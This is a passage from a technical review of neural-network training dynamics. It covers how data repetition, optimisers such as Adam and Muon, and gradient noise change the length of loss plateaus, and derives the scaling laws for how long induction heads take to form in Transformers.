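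They also tried mixing a small repeated set into a stream of new examples. To train models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, they drew a quarter of the training data from 50,000 randomly chosen examples. The models learned to recognise 67 of the divisors from 1 to 100 on average, compared with 25 when every example was new. Choosing the repeated examples by hand brought little or no improvement.

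The toy model does not readily explain this result. Suppose K fixed tokens in perpendicular directions share the repetition probability p equally. The general formula gives a speed-up of √(1 + p²(d/K − 1)), which falls to 1 when K reaches d. Repeating thousands of varied examples spreads the extra signal over so many directions that almost no imbalance remains. In Charton and Kempe's experiment, each repeated example came up only about once in 200,000.

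Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Less Data, Faster Training*. One of their tasks has 20 inputs, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them. They trained a network by gradient descent on either all 2²⁰ possible combinations of inputs or a random subset of 2¹⁴. Training took about 1,500 steps on the subset and more than 2,000 on the full set. Each run used every example in its dataset once per step, so the gap cannot come from repeating examples more often per step.

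One explanation is that chance correlations in the small dataset speed up early learning. The gradient for a network's input weights is proportional to its output weights, which start small. In N random examples, chance correlations have a typical size of 1/√N, so they are larger in a smaller dataset. In a simplified model, these correlations can make the output weights grow faster than the true signal would. Larger output weights then speed up learning in the input layer. The small dataset therefore helps the network escape the saddle by quickly enlarging one of the small factors in the product, the output weights.

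If this explanation is right, even data with random labels should help. Liu and colleagues trained first on a small set of such data and then switched to the real task, which sped up learning about as much as starting with true labels did. They also closed the gap on this task by choosing better starting scales for the layers. In Transformers, training on fresh data worked best when the query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, started at eight times their usual size.

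These tests are strong evidence that repetition on such tasks can compensate for badly balanced starting weights. They do not rule out the mechanism of Zucchet and colleagues, in which the model learns something true about a frequent token. They also do not establish how Charton and Kempe's mixed training works. In that experiment, the benefit disappeared unless each batch combined repeated and new examples, whereas Liu and colleagues sped up learning by training on the small set first.

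### Repetition in language-model pretraining

Recent tests on ordinary text mostly show that repetition harms performance. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens in every run, and only the number of repeats varied. The loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where a moderately large set of documents recurred many times. At the largest scale tested, a run without repetition matched the loss of the worst setting using only about two thirds of the compute.

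The harm from repetition also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating mathematical text four times instead of using new text raised the loss only slightly. For Wiki text, two passes did modest harm and further repeats did substantial harm.

Both experiments measured loss on held-out text, not when particular abilities appeared, so repetition could still have made some abilities appear earlier. But web text already contains many near-copies and very uneven word frequencies, so there is less to gain from adding more. Liu and colleagues do not expect their effect to be directly visible in many real-world text collections. Zucchet does not settle whether natural language is already close to the best degree of skew. Chan and colleagues give an exponent of about 1 for word frequencies in many languages, which is higher than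 the best value in the biography experiments, although frequencies of words and of people may not have the same effect.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested timing more directly, using a different data curriculum in which models trained first on synthetic data and then on natural text. With one kind of synthetic data, one run learned to identify which of two named people is the recipient of an action in a sentence. No run that started on natural text did so within 5,000 steps. There were only four random seeds, and the timing varied widely between them, so this is weak evidence that the synthetic data helped.

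## Does the law hold in full Transformers with practical optimisers?

The toy attention model predicts a wait proportional to √d·T/B, but it has one trainable score per position and learns by gradient flow. A Transformer computes its scores from the tokens, trains several layers at once, and usually learns with Adam. Zucchet and colleagues therefore repeated the regression task with small Transformers.

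### The Transformer test

Their standard network had two layers with four attention heads each, where each head is a separate set of attention scores. They left out layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and makes this task easier. They trained with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001, on batches of 32 sequences, with five random seeds.

They also made the task more realistic. The relevant token now appeared at a random position in each sequence, and an extra feature marked it with a 1. The network had to learn to use this feature to find the token. The plateau ended when the loss had fallen to a fifth of its starting value.

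The loss again stayed almost flat and then dropped abruptly. A power law fitted the plateau lengths, now measured in training steps, with an R² of 0.995:

plateau length = 0.76·d^1.29·T^0.80·B^−0.80.

| Change | Effect on the wait in the toy model | Effect in the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the dimension d | 1.4 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
| Twice the context length T | 2 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
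| Twice the copies B | 0.5 times as long | 0.57 times as long |

Every effect has the predicted direction, but the exponents differ from the predicted ones. Context length matters more than dimension in the toy model but less in the Transformer. The exponents of T and B are equal in size only because the fitted formula again contained just the ratio T/B. The exponent of T may be too low, because some runs with long contexts were still on the plateau when training stopped at 50,000 steps.

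No power law fitted the results for cross-sample repetition, partly because the wait was hard to measure. After the drop, networks trained with different repetition probabilities p improved at very different speeds, so the measured wait depended heavily on the chosen threshold. Zucchet and colleagues moved the threshold to four fifths of the starting loss and chose between two learning rates for each setting. Repetition still shortened the plateau, and more so at high dimension, as the theory predicts.

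### What changes the exponents

To find out where the exponents come from, they varied the network, the task and the optimiser:

| Setting | Fitted plateau length |
|---|---|
| Several network sizes, Adam | 1.03·d^1.27·T^0.70·layers^0.06·heads^0.16 |
| Random position, marked token, Adam | 1.43·d^1.31·T^0.58 |
| Fixed position, marked token, Adam | 4.20·d^1.22·T^0.29 |
| Fixed position, no mark, Adam | 4.61·d^1.21·T^0.30 |
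| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.45·d^1.31·T^0.57 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 6.42·d^1.44·T^1.07 |

Network size had little effect on the wait. With the same learning rate for every size, doubling the number of layers lengthened the wait by about 4%, and doubling the number of heads lengthened it by about 12%. The separate fits suggest that size may affect the exponent of T, which is 0.57 with one layer and one head but 0.80 with two layers and four heads. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that size hardly changes the exponents of d and T, but their formula for this experiment uses the same exponents for every network, so it cannot show whether size changes them.

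Fixing the position of the relevant token roughly halved the exponent of T, whether or not the extra feature marked the token. The network probably used the position instead of the mark. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the mark is a weaker signal because the network first mixes it with the d other numbers that make up the token. Fixing the position makes the task more like the toy model, where the position is also fixed, but it moves the exponent of T further from the predicted 1.

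Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) raised the exponent of T to 1.07, close to the theoretical value, so the optimiser seems to explain most of the disagreement about context length. It doesn't explain the disagreement about dimension. The theory gives an exponent of 0.5 for d, but the exponent was above 1.2 in every Transformer experiment and highest with SGD, and these experiments don't show why.

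Adam was also much faster. Dividing the two fits gives a speed-up of 4.4·d^0.13·T^0.50, or about 61 for d = T = 64. The formula gives 122 for d = 64 and T = 256, but this is an extrapolation, because the largest speed-up Zucchet and colleagues report is just under a hundredfold.

They tuned the two learning rates by hand, to 0.005 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. These rates are not directly comparable, because SGD multiplies its rate by the gradient, while Adam's rate is roughly the distance a weight moves per step when its gradient is steady. At these settings, SGD moves a weight as far as Adam only when the gradient is about 0.02, and gradients on the plateau are usually much smaller.

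### Why rescaling the gradient shortens the wait

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, it then changes the weight by

−η·m/√v,

apart from a correction early in training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at some value g, then m is g and √v is the size of g. The step has size η whether g is a thousandth or a millionth. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (2025) attributes much of Adam's success to this property. Gradients in a Transformer differ greatly in size, so SGD needs a learning rate small enough for the largest ones, and then barely moves the weights with small ones.

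The two-weight saddle from the first section shows the effect on the wait. The downhill weight y started at 0.0001, the escape rate λ was 0.01, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 took about 9,200 steps to reach 1. Its first step was 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or a ten-millionth. An optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves y by 0.001 at every step reaches 1 in 1,000 steps. Halving λ doubles the wait for gradient descent but has no effect on this optimiser's wait. Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle also makes almost no difference to this optimiser's wait.

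The same argument applies to a product of several small weights. If each weight grows by a fixed amount η per step, it takes (ρ − ε)/η steps to grow from ε to an exit size ρ, however many small weights there are. The three cases in Rawal and DeWeese's law, which assumes gradient flow, then reduce to one.

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, analysed this difference for products of L weights, using updates based only on the gradient's sign as a stand-in for Adam. Suppose one weight starts at zero and the others at a small value c. Under gradient flow, the product starts to change at a speed proportional to c^(2(L−1)), because the small weights shrink both the gradient and the effect of the weight that moves. Sign-based updates ignore the gradient's size, so the speed is proportional to c^(L−1). For three weights and c = 0.01,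 the speeds are proportional to 10⁻⁸ under gradient flow and 10⁻⁴ under sign-based updates.

Jacobs and colleagues' experiments on real networks are less clear. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with small learning rates. Adam reached 95.2% accuracy and SGD only 19.2%, and the Hessian at the end of the SGD run had more and stronger negative eigenvalues. They take this as a sign that SGD had not escaped a saddle. But negative curvature can also occur where the gradient is far from zero, and SGD reached 93.6% with a larger learning rate. Either a saddle or a gentle slope could explain why SGD made little progress with small steps.

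#### Noise brings part of the wait back

In practice, each gradient comes from a small batch and contains noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then v averages about g² + σ², so Adam's average step is roughly

η·g/√(g² + σ²).

When g is much larger than σ, this is the full step η. When g is much smaller, it is about (η/σ)·g, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of η/σ. The weight then grows exponentially again. For the saddle above, with η = 0.001, the formula gives:

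| Noise in the gradient of y | Steps from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1,700 |
| 0.01 | about 9,400 |

In the last row, η/σ is 0.1, the same as the step size in the gradient descent example, and most of Adam's advantage is gone. The table includes only the average step, but noise also moves the weight at random, which can shorten the wait for either method.

This may explain why Adam weakened the effect of context length in the Transformers without removing it. In the toy attention model without noise, sign-based updates would raise the relevant token's score by η per step and lower the others by η. The relevant token would get half the attention after about ln(T)/(2η) steps, so the wait would grow only with the logarithm of T. Adam's measured exponent of 0.57 lies between this logarithmic growth and SGD's exponent of 1.07. Varying the batch size would test this explanation,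 since larger batches have less noise, but Zucchet and colleagues did not vary it.

### Muon and the order of learning

Muon is a newer optimiser, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, while Muon rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. It splits this gradient into components by singular value decomposition and sets the strength of every nonzero component to one. In practice, Muon approximates this step and adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients, but most of the theory leaves out both.

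*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) applies this rule to the two-weight loss (s − ab)²/2, which describes one component of a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent makes a and b grow at a rate proportional to their size, whereas Muon increases each by η per step until ab reaches s, which takes about √s/η steps from a small start.

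Muon reverses the order in which components finish growing. For example, if two components have strengths 4 and 1 and all the weights start at 0.001, then under gradient flow the strong component reaches half its final value after 1.9 units of time and the weak one after 6.9. Under Muon with η = 0.001, both grow at the same rate, so the weak one finishes after about 1,000 steps and the strong one after about 2,000. This calculation assumes that the weights already line up with the components. Rhee and colleagues found that small random weights line up early in training, but they did not prove this in general.

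Muon can still get stuck near the saddle if its steps are too large. If a starts at −0.01 and b at 0.01, and each step has size 0.02, the two weights swap signs at every step and never escape. This is less likely when the steps are smaller relative to the starting weights. With a fixed learning rate, Muon also keeps oscillating around the solution, so the rate must fall towards the end of training.

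Escaping quickly may have a drawback. Gradient descent learns strong components first, so it passes through simple solutions before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, showed that a simplified Muon loses this bias in linear networks and in a simplified attention layer, where it learns all the heads at once. They then trained two-layer Transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which were not in the training data, almost as well as in steps of 2. The network trained with Muon could not count in steps of −2.

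In another of their experiments, which optimiser did better depended on the data. They added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied more on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When it was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and did worse than Muon. The researchers designed these small tasks to expose the difference between the optimisers, and the results do not show how often it matters in large models.

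Noise also changes how Muon learns. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, proved that strong noise makes Muon's average update proportional to the gradient of the end-to-end product, s − ab. In their model, each weight then starts growing at a speed proportional to s:

| Method | Growth of each weight near zero | Time to learn a component of strength s |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | in proportion to its size and to s | proportional to 1/s, times a logarithm |
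| Muon without noise | at a fixed speed | proportional to √s |
| Muon with strong noise | at a speed proportional to s | proportional to 1/√s |

Strong components come first again, but the long initial wait does not return. The noise in this model passes through the same small weights as the signal, so both shrink in proportion near the saddle. In simulations with small batches, the delays were more pronounced than the theory predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that real batch noise has a structure their model leaves out.

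They also trained a language model with 162 million parameters at three batch sizes. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank of its weight matrices, a measure of how many components they use, by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate increased with the batch size. The increase fits the theory, but it is tiny, and we can't tell from the rank at the end of training in what order the model learned things.

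In *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, Long, Gu and Xie (2026) studied noisy escape in a different model, in which the useful part of the gradient has few components and spreads over the whole matrix. For Muon, they derive an initial wait of order 1/(ηλ) times a logarithm of the noise-to-signal ratio, so the wait again depends on the curvature. For AdamW, a variant of Adam, they derive a wait that grows at least as the square root of the number of weights, because the noise in each weight hides its share of the signal. These results depend on idealised noise. The paper's introduction also states a stronger penalty for AdamW than its theorem does.

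### Escape by gradient noise

Noise can also help a network escape by moving it away from the saddle. Without noise, gradient descent takes exponential time to pass the chain of saddles that Du and colleagues constructed. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) had already analysed a simple remedy in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*. When the gradient is very small and their algorithm has not recently added noise, it moves the weights to a random point within a small radius and then continues with gradient descent.

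The random move resets the distance from the saddle, so each escape in the chain takes about as long as the one before. With D weights, a random move of length r has a component of about r/√D along any one downhill direction. Starting from r/√D instead of r lengthens the escape by only about ln(D)/(2λ), so the number of weights has little effect. Jin and colleagues' bound on the total number of steps grows only as a power of ln D, if the smoothness of the loss does not depend on D.

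With constant weak noise, the noise strength replaces the starting distance in the formula, but the curvature still sets the escape rate λ. Bakhtin's result gives a wait of order (1/λ)·ln(1/σ) for noise of strength σ near a strict saddle. For λ = 0.01 and σ = 0.00001, the wait to reach a distance of 1 is about 960 units of time. Making the noise a hundred times stronger shortens it to about 500, and halving λ instead lengthens it to about 1,840.

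Random batches do not always supply such noise. In the two-weight network with both weights at zero, the gradient is zero for every example, so random batches never move the weights.

Rawal and DeWeese also point out that results on escape by noise assume negative curvature, which is missing at the degenerate saddles of deep networks with small weights. Noise can still carry a network away from such a saddle, but the wait depends more on the noise's strength than it does at a strict saddle. In the cubic example from the first section, where dy/dt = λy², random motion takes about y²/σ² to reach a distance y, and growth from there takes about 1/(λy). These times are equal when y³ = σ²/λ, which gives a wait of order (λσ)^(−2/3). Making the noise a hundred times weaker therefore makes the wait about 22 times as long, whereas at a strict saddle it only adds a fixed amount.

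In the toy attention model, noise contributes little because the model starts with a nonzero gradient. This is consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that the model's noise-free equations closely match training by SGD.

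## How long does an induction head take to appear?

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To do this, a Transformer must learn two sparse attention patterns in different layers, and the later one depends on what the earlier one has copied. A Transformer can solve the regression task by learning only one such pattern.

### Two steps that need each other

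Suppose a model reads the sequence

cat 7 dog 2 owl 5 dog

and has to predict the next token. The numbers are assigned to the animals afresh in each sequence, so the model must find the answer, 2, in the context. An induction head does this in two steps:

- In an earlier layer, each position attends to the token just before it and stores a copy. The position of the 2 now also carries "dog".
- In a later layer, the final "dog" attends to positions that carry a copied "dog". It finds the 2 and passes it on as the prediction.

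Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that a single attention layer is not enough, because the 2 and the final "dog" have nothing in common until after the first step.

Neither step is useful alone. With only the copying step, each position holds a copy of the previous token, but the later layer still averages over all positions and doesn't use the copies. With only the matching step, the later layer searches for a copied "dog", but no position has one.

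Training can start because uniform attention already copies a little information from earlier tokens. If each position in the earlier layer averages over all the tokens before it, "dog" makes up a third of the average at the 2, a quarter at "owl" and a fifth at the 5. The 2 is the right position to match, and it carries the strongest trace of "dog", so matching helps slightly. In a long context, this trace is very faint.

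Olsson and colleagues (2022) brought induction heads to wide attention with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They credited these heads with most of Transformers' in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up new associations from the context without any change to the weights. They also found that induction heads form at the same time as training loss drops sharply and in-context accuracy rises. According to Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, the 2022 paper's evidence covers language models of different sizes.

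### The wait in associative recall

Zucchet and colleagues measured the wait on associative recall, the key-value task from their repetition experiments. A list of N_pairs pairs and the queried key make a sequence of 2·N_pairs + 1 tokens. Keys and values come from the same vocabulary of N_tokens tokens, and each sequence has its own random mapping from keys to values. They trained Transformers with four layers and four heads per layer, and counted the steps until accuracy reached 5%. Without repetition in the data, the best fit was

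wait = 0.55·N_tokens^0.79·N_pairs^2.25,

with an R² of 0.982. Doubling the vocabulary makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long. With 256 tokens, the formula gives about 4,700 steps for 8 pairs and 107,000 for 32.

Although the circuit has two steps, accuracy rose in a single jump. In a run with 32 pairs, the copying pattern formed in the third layer at about the same time as the matching pattern formed in the fourth.

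Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for the number of pairs is high because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together, and each adds its own exponent. They did not test this. Their regression experiments with Adam and a randomly placed token gave exponents between 0.57 and 0.80 for one pattern, so two would total between 1.1 and 1.6, well below 2.25. They attribute the low exponent for vocabulary size to the network's residual connections, which carry tokens forward unchanged and leave the other layers less to learn.

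Two details of the measurement may have inflated the exponents. Zucchet and colleagues chose among three learning rates, and the harder settings needed smaller ones, which alone lengthens a wait counted in steps. The 5% threshold is also low for short lists. A model that picks a value from the context at random is right 5% of the time with 20 pairs, and more often with fewer, so it can reach the threshold without an induction head.

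### From thousands of weights to three

Muşat and colleagues derived the exponent mathematically for a simpler model. They first trained a two-layer Transformer with one attention head per layer on sequences of eight pairs and a query. Its weights had a simple structure that matched the circuit described above. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the query with what the first had copied, and the output layer reproduced the token the second layer had found.

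In the simplified model, the context consists of N pairs, each with an item and a label that are random vectors with D entries. Each pair also has a random position vector, and the label carries a copy of it with the two halves swapped, so that the first layer can learn to link the label to its item. The model concatenates the layers' outputs instead of adding them. It has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32, and all start at zero.

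Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves these weights in only 19 directions, whatever the values of D and N. The proof applies the symmetry argument to rotations. If we rotate all items and labels in the same way, the distribution of the data does not change, so the average gradient must have the same symmetry. This restricts each block of weights:

- A block that links items or labels with one another has a gradient A that satisfies A = EAEᵀ for every rotation or reflection E. Only multiples of the identity matrix do, so a single number describes the block.
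- A block that links items or labels with positions has zero gradient, because flipping the sign of every position vector would reverse the gradient without changing the data distribution.
- A block that links positions with positions needs two numbers, one for the plain position vectors and one for the swapped version.

This leaves 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. Zero weights have this structure, and training that starts from them preserves it. The proof assumes gradient descent on the average loss over all possible data, but training on random batches produced the same structure.

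In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head:

- The previous-token weight α makes each label attend to its item.
- The matching weight β makes the query attend to positions where the first layer has copied the same item.
- The output weight γ passes on what the second layer has found.

When Muşat and colleagues kept the other 16 at zero, the loss followed almost the same curve and dropped slightly earlier. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the other 16 do not matter for the wait.

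### Why the wait grows as the square of the context length

The timing theorem covers gradient flow with only these three weights, all starting at zero. It assumes all vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which requires D to be at least 2N. The query is always about the last pair, and no position attends to itself. The model still needs the full circuit, because the position vectors are random and do not reveal which pair is last.

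Muşat and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, γ passes 1/2 first, after a time of order N. Then β passes 1/2, followed by α, both after times of order N².

The output weight γ can learn before attention changes. Under uniform attention, the second layer passes on the average of 2N items and labels, and the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of it. Increasing γ therefore lowers the loss a little, and γ grows as

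dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N.

It passes 1/2 after about 0.69N units of time.

The matching weight β has to work through two weak links. The correct label gives only about 1/(2N) of its first-layer attention to its own item, so raising β by 1 raises the label's score by only 1/(2N). The label itself has 1/(2N) of the query's attention, so raising its score by a small amount changes its attention by only 1/(2N) times that amount. Multiplying the two, and including a factor of 2γ from the squared error, gives

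dβ/dt ≈ γ·exp(α)/(2N²).

The factor exp(α) appears because a larger α strengthens the trace of the item that β has to match.

The previous-token weight α has no effect while β is zero, because the second layer then ignores whatever the first one copies. Once β is positive, α grows β times as fast as β does:

dα/dt ≈ β·dβ/dt.

Muşat and colleagues describe the gradient for α as very strong once β and γ have emerged. In these equations, however, the gradient is still of order 1/N² when β passes 1/2, and it becomes strong later.

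They checked the theorem with simulations for different values of N. The three weights emerged in the predicted order, and the total time approached a quadratic curve. For α and β, they used a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5 to make the gap between them clearer. The simulations trained only the three weights on perpendicular inputs, so the results confirm the calculation but do not test how well it describes a full Transformer.

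### When does the loss drop?

Muşat and colleagues count the induction head as present once all three weights exceed 1/2. To see whether the loss has dropped by then, we can solve their equations approximately for large N. This calculation is not in the paper. Since dα/dt ≈ β·dβ/dt and both weights start at zero,

α ≈ β²/2.

Once γ is close to 1, the equation for β becomes

dβ/dt ≈ exp(β²/2)/(2N²).

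This is the equation for the toy attention model of Zucchet and colleagues, with β in place of the map w, α in place of the score advantage Δa, and an escape rate λ of 1/(2N²). The wait is again about 1.25/λ, which is now 2.5N². For N = 100, the weights develop as follows:

| Time | Output weight γ | Matching weight β | Previous-token weight α | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.38% |
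| 9,700 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.50% |
| 17,200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 24,100 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.57% |

The loss then drops steeply at around 25,000. At 17,200, when all three weights have reached 1/2, the correct label still places only 0.8% of its attention on its item, compared with 0.5% at the start. The definition therefore marks a point about two thirds of the way through the plateau. The drop also comes after a time of order N², so defining the time by the drop instead would give the same exponent.

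The calculation also explains how weights that grow one after another can produce a single jump. Attention in both layers stays nearly uniform until the last few per cent of the wait. Then both attention patterns sharpen at almost the same time, as they did in the four-layer Transformers.

As in the toy model, the plateau here is a gentle slope, not an exact saddle. With γ = 1 and the other two weights at zero, β still has a gradient of 1/(2N²), with one factor of 1/N from each of the two uniform attention layers. This supports the suggestion that exponents add, at least for gradient flow. The closeness of 2 and 2.25 is weaker evidence, because Adam reduced the effect of context length in the regression task and probably does so here too.

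### A much shorter wait for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also derived how long an induction head takes to form, but found that this time grows more slowly than the sequence length. Their sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain has ten states and its own random table of transition probabilities. To predict well on a new chain, the model has to find earlier occurrences of the current state and average over the states that followed them. A circuit that does this is called a statistical induction head.

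A two-layer Transformer trained on sequences from Markov chains first learned to predict each state by how often it had appeared in the sequence. After a plateau, it abruptly began to predict from the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This happened only if the training data came from enough different chains, about 94 in the main setting. With fewer, the model memorised the chains instead.

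To calculate the length of the plateau, Gibson and colleagues used the symmetry between states to simplify the Transformer. Two weights dominated the simplified model's training, a previous-token weight δ in the first layer and a matching weight β in the second. A rough calculation, which replaces sums over the sequence with their expected values, suggests that the plateau is a saddle where the loss depends only on the product βδ. At such a saddle, both weights could become negative as easily as positive, but training the simplified model always made both positive.

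A more careful calculation gives a small gradient for each weight:

dβ/dt ≈ I·H_N/(3N)

dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N)

Here N is the sequence length and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, about ln N + 0.58. I and F are positive numbers that depend on the chains but not on N. For ten states, F is about 0.08.

The gradient for β again comes from the faint copying by uniform attention. If the state at position i follows an occurrence of the current state, its first-layer average includes that occurrence with a weight of about 1/i. Summing these contributions gives H_N.

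The gradient for δ arises because, averaged over random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the state before the current one. Attending to the previous state therefore improves predictions a little, through a direct path from the first layer to the output. The finished induction head does not use this path.

β grows faster than δ, and once both are around 1 the loss drops steeply. The wait is therefore of order N/H_N, or roughly N/ln N. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this in the simplified model and in a two-layer Transformer without the first feed-forward layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

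They also tested the explanation for δ by replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence with a random one. This removes the slight tendency to return but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, but δ now grew in proportion to time squared, because only β was driving it.

These results are for models that predict only the state after a full sequence. Language models train autoregressively, predicting the next token at every position. The traces are stronger in the short contexts at early positions, and averaging over all positions gives a wait of about 2N/(ln N)². Increasing N from 256 to 1,024 makes this wait about 2.6 times as long, compared with about 3.2 times for full sequences and 16 times for a quadratic wait. Gibson and colleagues report that the scaling also holds for autoregressive training with plain gradient descent, but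 that more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings have effects the theory leaves out.

### Why the exponents differ

The tasks differ mainly in how often the context contains a useful match. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the queried item occurs once before the query, so only one position holds the answer. That position carries a trace of the item of about 1/(2N) and receives 1/(2N) of the query's attention, so the gradient for β is of order 1/N². In a Markov chain with ten states, a sequence of 1,000 contains the current state about 100 times. Each position that follows one of these occurrences receives only 1/N of the attention, but the number of such positions grows with N, and their contributions add up to a gradient of order H_N/N.

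Muşat and colleagues always query the last pair, where the first-layer average contains the weakest trace of the previous token. If the query were about a randomly chosen pair instead, the same calculation would give a gradient of order (ln N)/N² at the start of the plateau, and so a wait of order N²/ln N. The logarithm comes from early positions, where the average covers fewer tokens. An average over three tokens contains a much stronger trace of the previous token than an average over a thousand.

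In the formula of Gibson and colleagues, the constant I is roughly 1/C for large C if all C states are about equally common, so the wait is of order CN/ln N. With C fixed at ten, this grows as N/ln N. If C grew in proportion to N, each state would occur only a few times per sequence, and the wait would again grow as N²/ln N. This is a rough extrapolation, because the formula assumes sequences much longer than the number of states, but it suggests that both results describe the same process on data with different amounts of repetition within a sequence.

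The other differences between the two studies matter less for the exponent. Muşat and colleagues use squared error and start the output weight at zero, while Gibson and colleagues use cross-entropy loss and start with output weights that already pass on the average of the context. Waiting for the output weight to grow from zero adds a time of order N, which is small compared with N². Gibson and colleagues also give the first layer a trainable preference for each relative position, whereas Muşat and colleagues make it learn to match position vectors, but in both models the previous-token weight grows more slowly than the matching weight during the plateau. The studies also define N differently, but a context with N pairs has 2N + 1 tokens, so this changes only the constant.

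Associative recall without repetition is closer to Muşat and colleagues' task because each key appears once in the list. An exponent near 2 is therefore more plausible for this kind of recall than one near 1.

### A threshold in the amount of data

An induction head can also fail to form because the training set is too small. Lavie and colleagues studied only the first half of the circuit, in a single attention layer that must output the previous token at every position. Their theory uses Bayesian statistics to calculate the most probable attention pattern, given a training set of P sequences of length L and a prior that favours small weights. It does not follow training over time.

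Softmax attention has two candidate solutions, one with nearly uniform attention and one that attends to the previous token. To copy, the network must score the previous token higher than the others by an amount of order ln L, and the prior penalises the square of this gap. The benefit of fitting the data grows in proportion to P/L, so copying becomes the better solution when P passes a threshold of order L·(ln L)². The most probable attention pattern then jumps from nearly uniform to copying, a jump that physicists call a first-order phase transition.

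To test this, Lavie and colleagues trained separate networks with Adam on training sets of different sizes. In one series of experiments, the final loss dropped abruptly at about 300 sequences, close to the prediction. At the threshold, nearly uniform attention is still a local minimum where training could have become stuck, but every softmax run reached the better solution.

With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the network learned to average over the whole context when the training set was small. As the training set grew, the network shifted gradually to copying, which required on the order of L^(3/2)·V^(1/2) sequences, where V is the vocabulary size. The softmax therefore causes the abrupt change with training set size in this model, just as its exponential makes the plateau end abruptly in the toy attention model.

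Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning. They compare finished networks trained on different amounts of data, so their result does not rule out warning signs within a single training run. In the three-weight model, α and β rise throughout the plateau even though the loss barely changes.

They also point out that a formula for the waiting time cannot show whether a change is a true phase transition or a fast but smooth change. In making this point, they describe the model of Muşat and colleagues as linear and match its two timescales to their own two stages for linear attention. But that model uses softmax in both layers, so the comparison is doubtful.

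Too little training data and slow weight growth can each delay an induction head. If a fixed training set has too few sequences, longer training should not produce lasting copying. A model that gets new sequences in every batch may see enough of them almost immediately. Muşat and colleagues trained their two-layer Transformer on 512 new sequences per step, more than the 300 or so at which copying appeared in the experiments of Lavie and colleagues. The tasks differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but when the data is always new, slow weight growth is the more likely cause of a long plateau.

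## Why do abilities arrive one after another?

The three weights of an induction head grow at different times, but the loss drops only once, because no part of the circuit helps much without the others. When each part of a task is useful on its own, the loss can fall in several steps, with a plateau before each. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle training. The network leaves one saddle, then stalls near another where part of the task is still unlearned.

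### The second saddle

Suppose a linear network has to learn two components, of strengths 4 and 1, and each has its own pair of weights:

L = (4 − a₁b₁)²/2 + (1 − a₂b₂)²/2.

If all four weights start at 0.001, the two products are half learned at times 1.9 and 6.9, as in the comparison with Muon. Between those times, the network is close to the point a₁ = b₁ = 2, a₂ = b₂ = 0. The gradient there is zero, and the loss has fallen from 8.5 to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 comes entirely from the second component. The curvature along the line a₂ = b₂ is −1, so this point is also a saddle, with an escape rate of 1, compared with 4 at the origin.

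The second wait begins during the first. By time 1.9, the second pair of weights has already grown from 0.001 to about 0.007. For strengths s₁ and s₂ and starting weights of size ε, the weaker pair has reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the stronger pair is of order one. The second plateau therefore lasts about

(1/s₂ − 1/s₁)·ln(1/ε),

or 5.2 units here. It disappears if the two strengths are equal.

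### Deep linear networks

Jacot and colleagues conjectured that a deep linear network starting from very small random weights passes through a sequence of such saddles. The rank of a matrix is the number of components with nonzero strength in its singular value decomposition. The network's end-to-end matrix has rank zero at the origin and a higher rank at each later saddle, where the network computes the same function as a narrower network at a local minimum of its own loss.

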